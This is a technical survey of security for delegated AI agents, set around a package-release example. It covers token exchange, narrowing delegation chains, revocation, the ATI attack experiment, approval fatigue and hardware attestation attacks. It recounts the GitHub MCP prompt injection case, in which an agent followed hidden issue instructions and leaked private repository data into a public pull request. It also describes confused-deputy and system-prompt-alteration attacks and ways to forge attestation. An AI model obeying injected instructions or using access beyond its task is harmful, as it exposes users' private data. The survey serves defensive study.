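When one service or agent needs to call another on someone's behalf, it can use OAuth's *token exchange* to trade its existing token for a new one that names a *subject* (on whose behalf it is acting) and an *actor* (who is acting). The registry could then receive a request marked "release agent, acting for the release manager" instead of one that appears to come from her directly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that the new token can also list a chain of actors and restrict who may act for whom.

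Parties in different organisations still need a common source of trust. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses the company's existing login provider for this. Suppose the code host already lets the company's employees sign in through that provider. An agent application sends the provider proof that the release manager has logged in and requests access to the code host. If the company's policy allows it, the provider issues a signed grant, which the application exchanges for an access token at the code host. The company can then decide in one place which applications its agents may reach.

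According to Ganesan, enterprise login providers have adopted this method for agents, and MCP uses it too. The specification is still an IETF working draft, and Parecki and colleagues posted their fourth revision in May 2026. In the example, though, a public registry would first have to trust the company's login provider, and the grant would rest on the manager's login, with no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on. Ganesan would add this evidence by presenting the manager's login as the subject and the authenticator's signed statement about the agent as the actor.

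### When agents delegate to other agents

Suppose the company now uses three agents. An orchestrator plans the work and assigns the release to the release agent, which assigns the upload to a third agent.

| Limit | Orchestrator | Release agent | Upload agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | Library and plugin | Library | Library |
| Actions | Publish to test area, publish publicly | Publish to test area, publish publicly | Publish to test area |
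| Publications allowed | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ends at | 18:00 | 16:00 | 15:00 |
| Further levels of delegation | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For this to be safe, each agent's authority has to be a subset of the authority of the agent above it. At each step:

- packages(child) ⊆ packages(parent)
- actions(child) ⊆ actions(parent)
- publications(child) ≤ publications remaining(parent)
- end time(child) ≤ end time(parent)
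- levels(child) < levels(parent)

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes the limits on time and budget, and *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes the falling number of levels. If every step follows the rule, the upload agent can't have any authority that the release manager didn't give the orchestrator. In Ganesan's design, a child mandate also may not lower the required assurance level.

Suppose an attacker hijacks the release agent and tells it to let the upload agent publish the plugin as well. The request fails because the release agent has no authority over the plugin, even though the orchestrator does. *DelegateGuard* describes a similar case where an agent that handles confidential contracts tries to give a text-formatting agent permission to send data to an outside web address. The system rejects the grant before the formatting agent receives any work.

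Ordinary token exchange doesn't guarantee this. It records that the release agent passed work to the upload agent, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a client can request and receive wider permissions than an agent in the middle of the chain had. An identity provider might issue the token because the release manager has the right to publish the plugin.

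To catch this, the registry has to check the whole chain. In the method *AgentCap* (2026) proposes, it would start with the upload agent's grant and work back to the original one, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the authority has narrowed, and that nobody has revoked the grant. All the links must be valid at the same moment, so an earlier successful check doesn't count.

The release agent may publish only twice, but it could exceed that limit by creating three upload agents that may each publish once. Each child's budget is within the limit on its own, so the *AOS* design requires the children's combined budgets to stay within what the parent has left.

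Software also has to determine whether one permission is narrower than another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore makes an ordering of the possible permissions a condition of any narrowing. Package names are easy to order, and the *AOS* paper's example of "read customer case 123" against "read all support records" is not much harder. But no program can reliably decide whether "tidy up the release" is narrower than "prepare the release", which is another reason to express permissions as resources and actions. According to Otsuka and colleagues, both the NCCoE's project and industry guidelines also list the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption.

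The subset rule also misses cases where one agent gets another to use its authority without being given any of it. For example, the documentation agent can't publish, but a poisoned comment might make it ask the release agent to publish version 4.2. The release agent has permission and does so. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy* because it uses its legitimate authority for someone who doesn't have that authority. Zou and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting a session between two agents to the permissions that both have, so the release agent couldn't publish at the documentation agent's request.

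### Ending access during a session

A mandate may become a bad idea soon after it is granted. Suppose the release agent has an access token that lasts until 14:30, and the company discovers the poisoned bug report at 13:40. An administrator disables the agent at the identity provider, which stops it from obtaining new tokens. But a registry that checks only the token's signature and expiry time would keep accepting the old one for another 50 minutes. Huang and colleagues add that a service may also have stored the agent's permissions, which it then has to discard.

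*Shared Signals*, a set of specifications that the OpenID Foundation finalised in 2025, gives identity providers and services a standard way to notify each other of such changes. In the example, the identity provider would send a notice that the release agent's access has ended. If the registry subscribes to these notices, it can close the session at 13:40. Ganesan's authenticator also subscribes, and destroys the agent's keys when the notice arrives. If the machine fails a new attestation, the authenticator sends its own notice so that other services can respond.

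For the three-agent chain, ending the release agent's access should also end the upload agent's. In the system Zou and colleagues describe, revoking a parent's credential invalidates every credential below it. A revocation may take time to reach an agent that is offline or working on its own, so the *AOS* design records the longest acceptable delay for each grant, and uses short-lived grants and a live check for high-risk actions. The registry could check the agent's current status with the identity provider before every public release, because a late revocation can't recall a package that strangers have already installed. For the test area, it could rely on the stored permissions.

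### What a narrow mandate would have contained

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) shows what can happen when an agent has all of its user's permissions. It describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, through GitHub's official MCP server. Ganesan lists the attack as an incident, but the researchers demonstrated it in repositories they had set up, and no outside victim lost data.

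The test account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, so the researchers posted one with hidden instructions for an AI agent. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the hidden instructions, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a proposed change to the Pacman game, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

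heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because it was working through the user's account. Nobody stole a credential or exploited a bug in the MCP server, and GitHub would have authenticated every request correctly. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing each one.

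The user's task required much less access than the account allowed. A mandate for that task could have limited the agent to reading issues and proposing changes in the Pacman repository until 17:00. When the agent tried to open a private repository, the authenticator would not have signed, and GitHub would have rejected the request. The attacker's instructions would still have hijacked the agent, but it would have had no private data from GitHub to leak.

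An ordinary access token limited to one repository could have had the same effect, so the incident is better evidence for narrow permissions than for hardware keys or signed mandates. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for agents, whose needs change from task to task. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. Under that rule, the agent that read the Pacman issues could not have opened a private repository in the same session.

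Some jobs need access to both private data and untrusted input, however. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes the danger to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The release agent has all three by design, because it reads the company's private source code and strangers' bug reports, then publishes a public package. A one-repository rule might prevent it from doing its job, and a mandate that allows the job also allows some abuse.

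In the Pacman example, a hijacked agent with the narrow mandate could still have proposed malicious code to the game. A hijacked release agent could do more harm, even though its mandate covers only public releases of one library and expires on Friday. An attacker who controls what the agent reads can't use it to change the plugin, act on Saturday or publish without the release manager's approval. But if she approves version 4.2 without examining the package, the attacker's script will reach everyone who installs it.

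## How many attacks do the checks stop, and what do they cost to run?

The release agent might now need a certificate, a hardware report, a mandate and the release manager's approval before publishing anything. Most designs for such checks come with arguments about which attacks they would stop, but few researchers have tested how many they stop. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (November 2026) switched on a set of checks one layer at a time and counted the attacks that still succeeded.

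### The ATI experiment

ATI has five layers, and four of them can refuse a request:

- *Identity* checks that the sender signed the request with a private key.
- *Trust* checks that the sender has a current certificate from an authority the organisations have agreed to recognise.
- *Attestation* compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions.
- *Policy* checks every database read and write against three rules. A request from one organisation can't change another's records, nobody can process the same transaction twice, and the financial aid office can't release more than one record at a time.

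The accountability layer keeps a signed log and blocks nothing.

The researchers simulated eight organisations with offices like a university's, such as admissions and the registrar, though the attacks involved only two of them. They wrote 14 attack cases and ran each one 75 times, with three trials for every combination of five wordings and five models. Five judge models voted on whether each attack had failed. The share of failed attacks is called *containment*.

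Average containment was 43% with no checks and 84% with all four blocking layers. The researchers ran only 11 of the cases at every stage, and on those it rose from 40% to 80%. Six of the 14 cases show how uneven the gains were:

| Attack | What the attacker does | No checks | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Asks for a student's grades without any credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Swapped model | Runs the registrar's agent on a different model | 0% | 100% |
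| Altered system prompt | Adds a hidden command to the agent's own instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Replay | Resubmits a transfer approval that the office has already processed | 15% | 75% |
| Prompt injection | Hides a command in notes that the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| Collusion | Combines private data from two offices in one request | 31% | 32% |

The checks didn't noticeably interfere with normal work. Agents completed 82 of 90 ordinary tasks (91%) without the checks and 83 of 90 (92%) with them. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request.

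### Why some rates reach 100% and others don't move

The identity layer rejects any request without a key, so the outsider's request never reaches the agent's model. The attestation layer detects the swapped model and the altered prompt before the model runs. Without these layers, the attacks failed only when a model happened to refuse. The model swap always succeeded because the substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the registrar's work.

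The 75 trials are less informative than they look because they effectively repeat the same comparison. When a check runs before the model, changing the model or the wording doesn't affect the result. A score of 100% shows that the code works as intended, as an ordinary software test would.

The policy rules depend more on the model's behaviour. The replay rule looks for the transaction's ID in the database entry, and some models left the ID out. The rule against changing another organisation's records applies only when the agent calls the function that writes to the database. Adding the policy layer raised containment of that attack from 16% to 71%.

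The prompt injection result barely changed, from 51% to 52%, a difference of one trial out of 75. As with the poisoned bug report, the sender, certificate and build were all valid. The hidden command was to print a token chosen by the attacker, which no policy rule forbids. Models varied widely around the average. Two never resisted the injection, and another resisted it 93% of the time.

ATI might still limit the harm from some injections. The policy rule should block a hijacked agent that tries to change another organisation's records, but this attack case didn't test that.

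Collusion looks the same as a legitimate task that needs information from two offices, so a rule against it would also block legitimate work. ATI instead flags the request in its log for someone to review later.

### How much weight the results can bear

The 84% is an average across the attacks the researchers chose, with each counting equally. A service's real attackers would have their own preferences. If nine in ten used prompt injection and one in ten swapped the model, ATI's figures would give:

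- without checks: 0.9 × 51% + 0.1 × 0% = 46%
- with checks: 0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 100% = 57%

The rates are also noisy. Containment of a staff member's bulk export fell from 96% to 81% as the researchers added layers, although the new layers should not have helped the attacker. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise. Only the large gains are well above that range.

Several features of the design matter more for the registry:

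- *One process.* All eight organisations ran inside a single program, with no hardware attestation. The attestation check was a comparison within that program, so the experiment says nothing about an attacker who controls the machine and reports the approved model while running another.
- *Stolen keys.* The case called "stolen certificate" used a certificate from an authority that the federation didn't recognise. The researchers didn't test a thief with a genuine certificate and its key, which is closer to what happened to Nx.
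- *Filled-in values.* For the expired certificate, the certificate from the wrong organisation and the altered system prompt, the researchers ran only the baseline and the layer that should stop the attack. They worked out the other values by reasoning.
- *Overlapping judges.* Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, but models with similar blind spots could agree and still be wrong.
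- *Failed replies.* Some models returned empty or rate-limited replies in the early runs, and the researchers didn't screen these out. If the judges counted an empty reply as a failed attack, the baseline would look better than it should.

The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all old or small by late 2026. Their age and size make little difference to checks that run before the model, but could change the other rates a lot. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) gives no reason to expect newer models to resist attacks better. It reports 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when agents decided one step at a time and 79.05% when they planned first. Attacks on GPT-5 and on Gemini 3 Flash each succeeded more than 90% of the time in the step-by-step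 mode. These attacks differed from ATI's, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

Nguyen and Husain have also released ATI as a software package, but all the results come from the simulation, which checks agents differently. In the simulation, an organisation checks the build of its own agent before that agent answers. In the package, the *calling* agent sends a signed report of its model, tools and system prompt, and the receiving organisation compares the report with values that the caller's certificate authority approved.

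The registry needs the package's method because the registry has to check an agent that somebody else runs. The method has no attack results yet. The host that runs the agent also writes the report, so a dishonest host could report the approved build while running a different one.

### Other tests of identity and permission checks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) both work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents. In *Delegation Without Trust*, they used scripts as test agents. The scripts always did what the attacker wanted, so the results did not depend on whether a model would refuse. A program called a *broker* checked every tool call against the agent's permissions.

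The broker stopped all four kinds of attack that succeeded without it: misuse of an agent's authority, token theft, permission escalation and sub-agent takeover. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the scheme depends on whatever protects that identity.

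In a synthetic system with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all of them with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. With the broker, the number of actions it can perform depends on its task and doesn't grow with the system. That result is more useful than the size of the reduction, because the researchers chose the 8,100.

This perfect score isn't comparable with ATI's 84%, because Dantuluri and Sundi count an attack as blocked if the agent can't exceed the authority it was given. ATI's prompt injection case counts as a success for the attacker even though the agent needs no extra authority to print a token. A hijacked release agent that publishes a malicious version 4.2 within its mandate would pass the broker's test.

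Dantuluri and Sundi also looked for similar protection in common tools for building agents. They found no built-in limits on a hijacked agent in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, and partial limits in MCP's authorisation rules. They ran the attacks only on LangGraph and assessed the others from their code or specifications.

ATI's six ordinary tasks may have been too simple to show how checks get in the way. *Bounded Agents* describes stricter checks, which compare each request with what the agent has already done in the session and block forbidden combinations. The test used 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests. The share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These results don't contradict ATI's, because ATI's ordinary tasks contained no attacks, but they do suggest that stricter checks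 can noticeably reduce the useful work agents complete.

A better test of ATI would use a public set of attacks and more recent models. *AgentCap* describes such a comparison, which uses the same 949 attacked tasks and 97 harmless ones for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. For each model, the tasks, settings and scoring are the same with and without the checks.

### Checks on real packages

The evidence closest to the package registry comes from pnpm, a program for installing npm packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) examines a pnpm setting that blocks a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases had. With this setting on, pnpm couldn't install the latest version of 16 of 1,000 popular packages (1.6%) or 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6%).

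In most cases the blocked release was a dependency, not the package the user had asked for. The 92 failures came from only 34 releases. Ten of these were backports, which apply a change from a newer version of the software to an older one, and they caused more than half of the failures. Three of the backports fixed published security vulnerabilities, so the rule sometimes blocked security fixes.

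Attackers had also published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers, the arrangement Nx now uses. These releases came from the expected source, so checking their origin wouldn't have exposed them. The count doesn't show how many other attacks the arrangement prevented.

### The time it takes to check a request

Checking signatures and certificates takes about 151 of ATI's 174 microseconds, and the policy rules and the log take about 24. Attestation takes only 0.2 microseconds because it compares a few values already in memory. That timing excludes hashing the system prompt. Nguyen and Husain took these measurements on one laptop and didn't test heavy traffic.

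The other permission checks are also quick. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker takes about 2.6 microseconds per decision, and the checks in *Bounded Agents* finish within 0.24 milliseconds 99% of the time. The broker is faster than ATI partly because it uses a shared secret instead of public-key signatures. That works well inside one company, but an outside registry would need the secret to check tokens, and could then use it to forge them.

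Collecting evidence from a real security chip takes much longer. *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes a system that uses a TPM to check gamers' computers for cheating software. The first attestation took 15.0 seconds on average, including 12.2 seconds to read and hash a log of about 8,000 measurements. Later attestations reused most of that work and took 2.98 seconds. The job is similar to attestation for an AI agent, though the use is different, and it takes about 15 million times as long as ATI's comparison. A delay of a few seconds would be a serious problem if every tool call needed a new hardware report, but it would hardly matter for a weekly release.

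### The cost of confidential computing

Signature checks happen once per request, whereas confidential computing can slow down everything the model does. On ordinary processors, memory encryption causes part of the slowdown. On GPUs, much of it comes from encrypting commands and data on their way to and from the chip.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the delay in detail. Sending one instruction to a B200 GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one setup, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation:

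185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

That is close to the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds. An ordinary step took 4.51 milliseconds, so confidential mode made it about 50% longer. Bundling instructions removes most of this delay, and larger batches of work spread it over more text. The GPU's calculations themselves take almost no extra time.

Two other studies measured older hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two newer models on a machine rented from Google.

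| Hardware and workload | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, Llama 2 | 5–6% with SGX, 6–11% with TDX | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Two Intel processors with TDX, Llama 2 | 12–24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% less text per second | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% less text per second | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B | 17.5% less text per second | Wang and colleagues |
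| One B200, Qwen3-8B on standard software | 34–39% less text per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four to eight B200s, a 229-billion-parameter model on tuned software | 1.5–3.6% less text per second | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The two H100 results differ by a factor of two or more. The studies used different cloud hosts, models and workloads, and Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause. The B200 results suggest that software settings could account for much of the gap. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but they also published the high ones.

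The penalty also depends on the workload. Chrapek and colleagues found that the H100's penalty shrinks as batches and inputs get larger, and *EnclaveX* reports the same pattern on the newer H200. On the B200s, the loss was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one) and much smaller for replies of 2,048. A coding agent that writes long files would therefore lose less than a chatbot that gives brief answers.

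Users would also notice the delay before a reply starts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this delay rose by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B.

For the release agent, suppose the model works for ten minutes to prepare version 4.2. The different costs would then be roughly:

- ATI-style checks on the publishing request: 0.0002 seconds
- A hardware report like the one in *TPM-Attest*: 3 to 15 seconds
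- Confidential computing that makes the model's work take 3% longer: 18 seconds
- Confidential computing at the 27% longer request times that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B: 2 minutes 42 seconds

If the model runs on its creator's servers, the library's company needs a confidential machine only for the agent's program. The company would avoid the GPU slowdown, but the machine's hardware report wouldn't cover the model.

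### What the slowdown means for the bill

If a confidential machine produces less text in an hour, each piece of text costs more. The cloud host may also charge a higher hourly price. Together, these give:

relative cost = (1 + price premium) / (1 − loss of throughput)

With no price premium, the 17.5% loss for Qwen3-30B makes each token about 21% more expensive. Wang and colleagues report a 21.1% "gap" for the same test because they divide by the confidential throughput. Their figure is the extra capacity to budget for when producing the same amount of text. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point.

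If the host charged 10% extra (an invented figure), each token on well-tuned B200s with a 3% loss would cost about 13% more, mostly because of the higher price. For a company comparing offers, the hourly rate matters as much as the benchmarks.

Chrapek and colleagues compared prices for two kinds of confidential machine. For small batches of Llama 2 7B, generating text on a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as on a confidential CPU, but the difference disappeared at a batch size of 128. A confidential CPU might suit a small model that handles a few requests at a time, though many coding agents need far larger models. The comparison doesn't show how much more a confidential machine costs than an ordinary one.

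### Keeping the approved measurements up to date

Hardware attestation also creates manual work, because after every update the verifier will reject uncompromised machines until someone adds the new measurement to the approved list. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) describes this problem for ordinary security patches, which may be frequent and install automatically. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms in Keylime, an open-source attestation system.

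An AI agent has more parts that change. Suppose the release agent's program, system prompt and operating system are each updated every week. The registry accepts the latest *v* versions of each, so that machines have time to update, and two versions of the model. It then has 2*v*³ approved hashes if one hash covers the whole build, or 3*v* + 2 if each part has its own hash.

| Accepted versions of each weekly part | Hashes for whole builds | Hashes for separate parts |
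|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 128 | 14 |

Using separate hashes keeps the list short, but it requires assuming that every combination of approved parts is safe. A new system prompt might refer to a tool that behaves differently in last month's version of the program. Accepting only the latest version also keeps the list short, but then any machine that updates a day late can't publish.

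Even with separate hashes, the three weekly parts produce 156 new measurements a year. If 1,000 companies publish through the registry and each edits its system prompt weekly, the registry would receive 52,000 new prompts a year. At one hour per review, it would need about 30 full-time reviewers for the prompts alone. It would probably have to let each company approve its own prompts and reserve independent review for the models and programs that many companies share.

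Changing versions without interrupting service also takes work. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) outlines a handover for a service that two parties must both approve. Each party approves the new version, the new machine passes attestation and receives its key, and the old machine loses its authorisation after finishing its remaining requests. The paper recommends measuring the pauses and the cost of readmitting machines, but reports neither.

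Digital signatures can reduce the burden. Under the 2021 paper's proposal, updates carry signatures for the files they change, so a verifier can recognise a legitimate update without a person adding every hash by hand. For the release agent, this means trusting whoever signs the updates. If the creator signs them, the registry again depends on the creator's word for each new version.

### When people stop reading the requests

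Human approval is the only check in the example that might catch a malicious release from the right agent, on the right build, with the right permissions. It takes people's time, and it may get less reliable the more they do it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. According to a blog post by Hyrax, Anthropic also tested whether people would notice dangerous commands, and the people tested blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). The rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic makes the classifier and was arguing for its use, so an independent test would be valuable.

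Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to one product:

- *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users before an experiment. Only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had switched on automatic approval. Some requests also hid what would happen. A routine-looking command to run a setup script, for instance, approves whatever code the script contains.
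- *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents, and reports rising approval and declining scrutiny. Some of the rise could reflect better agents, or reviewers learning which ones to trust.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work. A system that treats them as a sign of growing trust could therefore grant an agent broader permissions because users approved its requests without paying attention.

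The burden of approving agents' requests grows with the number of agents. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, said at a conference that some people now have over a hundred agents working for them, according to Biometric Update. If each of a hundred agents asked for five approvals a day, and each approval took 30 seconds, the person would spend more than four hours a day on approvals. At the same conference, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warned that policies for agents must avoid "consent exhaustion".

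*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in simulations that asking users for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones, but the best policy changed with the assumptions about how quickly people tire. The contents of the request matter too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that the most common kind shows a single line with a raw command, which gives the user very little to judge.

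If a mandate required approval only for public releases, the release manager would get perhaps one request a week. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with about 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they do seem to read them, and the release manager might read a weekly request with similar care.

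## How can the hardware, the keys and the identity providers fail?

A request to publish can carry a valid signature, hardware report and certificate and still come from an attacker. The registry's checks are reliable only if the agent alone uses its key, the chip signs only true reports, and the identity provider signs only names it has checked. Which condition fails depends on what the attacker controls.

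| Attacker controls | Statement that becomes false | Who might notice | What restores trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program on the agent's machine | The agent asked for this signature | The operator, from its own logs | Removing the malware |
| The host's software and firmware | This machine loaded the approved build | Often nobody, until someone publishes the flaw | New firmware that the verifier insists on, or new chips |
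| The physical machine | The same, or that the key never left the VM | Whoever guards the machine | New chips, or accepting only guarded machines |
| A second genuine machine | This report describes the machine making the request | A verifier that knows which machine to expect | Tying reports to known machines |
| The identity provider | This key belongs to the release agent | The real owner of the name, if it can see what the provider issues | Revoking certificates, or dropping the provider |

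### Using a key without copying it

A TPM prevents malware from copying the agent's key, but malware may still be able to use it. Suppose an engineer installs a malicious package on the laptop where the release agent runs. The malware runs under the same user account as the agent and sends the TPM its own publishing request to sign.

Ganesan's authenticator should refuse requests from programs it didn't launch, but that check runs in ordinary software. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. The registry would then receive a signature from the right key, with the right assurance level and a counter that has risen as expected, because there is still only one copy of the key.

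Hardware protection is still worth having here. The thief who took Nx's npm token could publish from any computer, whereas this attacker has to keep access to the laptop and request signatures one at a time. If the registry sends a fresh challenge for each request, the attacker can't stockpile signatures. The misuse ends when the company wipes the laptop.

The company might notice if the authenticator's log contains signatures that match none of the agent's tasks. Ganesan also suggests running each agent in a small virtual machine with its own attestation, which would separate the agent from other programs on the laptop. Requiring the release manager's approval would block releases she didn't expect, but the malware could still alter version 4.2 before the agent uploads it.

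### A host that controls the firmware

Confidential VMs are meant to withstand a hostile host, but two attacks published in 2026 broke AMD's version with software alone.

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the first, Fabricked, in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious host can interfere with how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up, so that the processor reports that its protections are on when they aren't. The host can then read and change the VM's memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time.

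The researchers confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* also describes it as affecting some Zen 5 products, although Tom's Hardware notes that AMD lists firmware updates for the two previous generations as well. The researchers had told AMD in August 2025, so for about eight months verifiers had no public warning that these reports could be false.

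AMD's chips have a way to restore trust after such a fix. Each chip contains a secret seed, and every version of the firmware gets a signing key derived from it by repeated hashing. In simplified form:

*s*₂₅₄ = H(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = H(*s*₂₅₄), and so on down to *s*₀

Firmware with security version 20 receives *s*₂₀, from which it can compute *s*₁₉ but not *s*₂₁. If version 20 has a flaw, AMD releases version 21, and verifiers require a signature from version 21 or later, which an attacker who has broken version 20 can't produce.

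This works only if nobody obtains the original seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from an EPYC chip of the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. Their attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, but no physical tampering. With the seed, an attacker can forge reports for every firmware version, including future ones.

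The attack starts by exploiting an old flaw to run unauthorised firmware. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls this step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction in April 2026, AMD replied that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" because the extraction depends on this legacy attack.

This is a reasonable answer for a company protecting its own servers, which can install newer firmware and keep it there. It is much less reassuring for the registry, because a dishonest operator can reinstall the old firmware on its own machine, extract the seed, and then sign reports that show the latest version. Updates can't remove the vulnerable start-up code, which is permanent. Shen and Qin's proposed repairs mostly involve changing the chip. A cautious registry would stop accepting Milan reports as proof of the build.

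### Attacks with physical access

Most other recent attacks involve the memory modules, which sit outside the processor and hold the VM's encrypted data.

| Attack | Affected systems | Access and approximate cost | Could it forge attestation? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC | Access to a memory module, or software alone with some modules; $10 | Yes | Firmware update |
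| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | A device between processor and memory; $50 | Yes | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A similar device; up to $1,000 | Yes | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | A similar device; under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | The same three technologies with DDR5 memory | Control of the host's software and a few minutes' access; under $200 | Yes, on TDX | Out of scope |

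The BadRAM attack makes a memory module appear larger than it is, so that two addresses refer to the same location and an attacker can overwrite data at one by writing to the other. Wilke, who helped discover it, reports in his dissertation that this was enough to forge SEV-SNP attestation, while Intel's SGX and TDX check for duplicate addresses at start-up. According to SecurityWeek, some manufacturers leave the relevant settings on their modules unlocked, which could allow the attack without physical access.

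Trust was also easiest to restore after BadRAM. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware that performs the missing check, and attestation reports now have a field showing that the check has finished and found no duplicates. A verifier can reject any report that doesn't confirm this.

Later attacks got around such start-up checks. In Battering RAM, the device behaves normally while the machine starts, then begins redirecting addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix the vulnerability. Intel recommends an integrity mode on some newer processors as additional protection against this type of attack.

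WireTap and TEE.fail work by watching memory traffic. The encryption on current server chips turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, so an attacker can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) prices the devices used in WireTap and Battering RAM at $50 to $1,000.

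Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was "UpToDate", so a verifier would have found nothing wrong with it. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own and ran GPU work with no protection. This defeats the link between processor and GPU described earlier, because a forged processor report can name any GPU.

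On AMD's chips, they instead extracted signing keys from inside a confidential VM. This could be just as bad for the release agent, because an attacker with the agent's private key could sign publishing requests from anywhere, even though the VM's report would be genuine and its measurements correct.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device that makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The attack doesn't require reading any encrypted data, and the encryption can't detect it because the old data still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the researchers used it to put a protected VM into debug mode and forge its attestation. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

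These weaknesses come from a design decision. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier technology for personal computers protected memory against tampering and replay, but only up to 512 MB. For the server version, Intel gave up those protections and raised the limit to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

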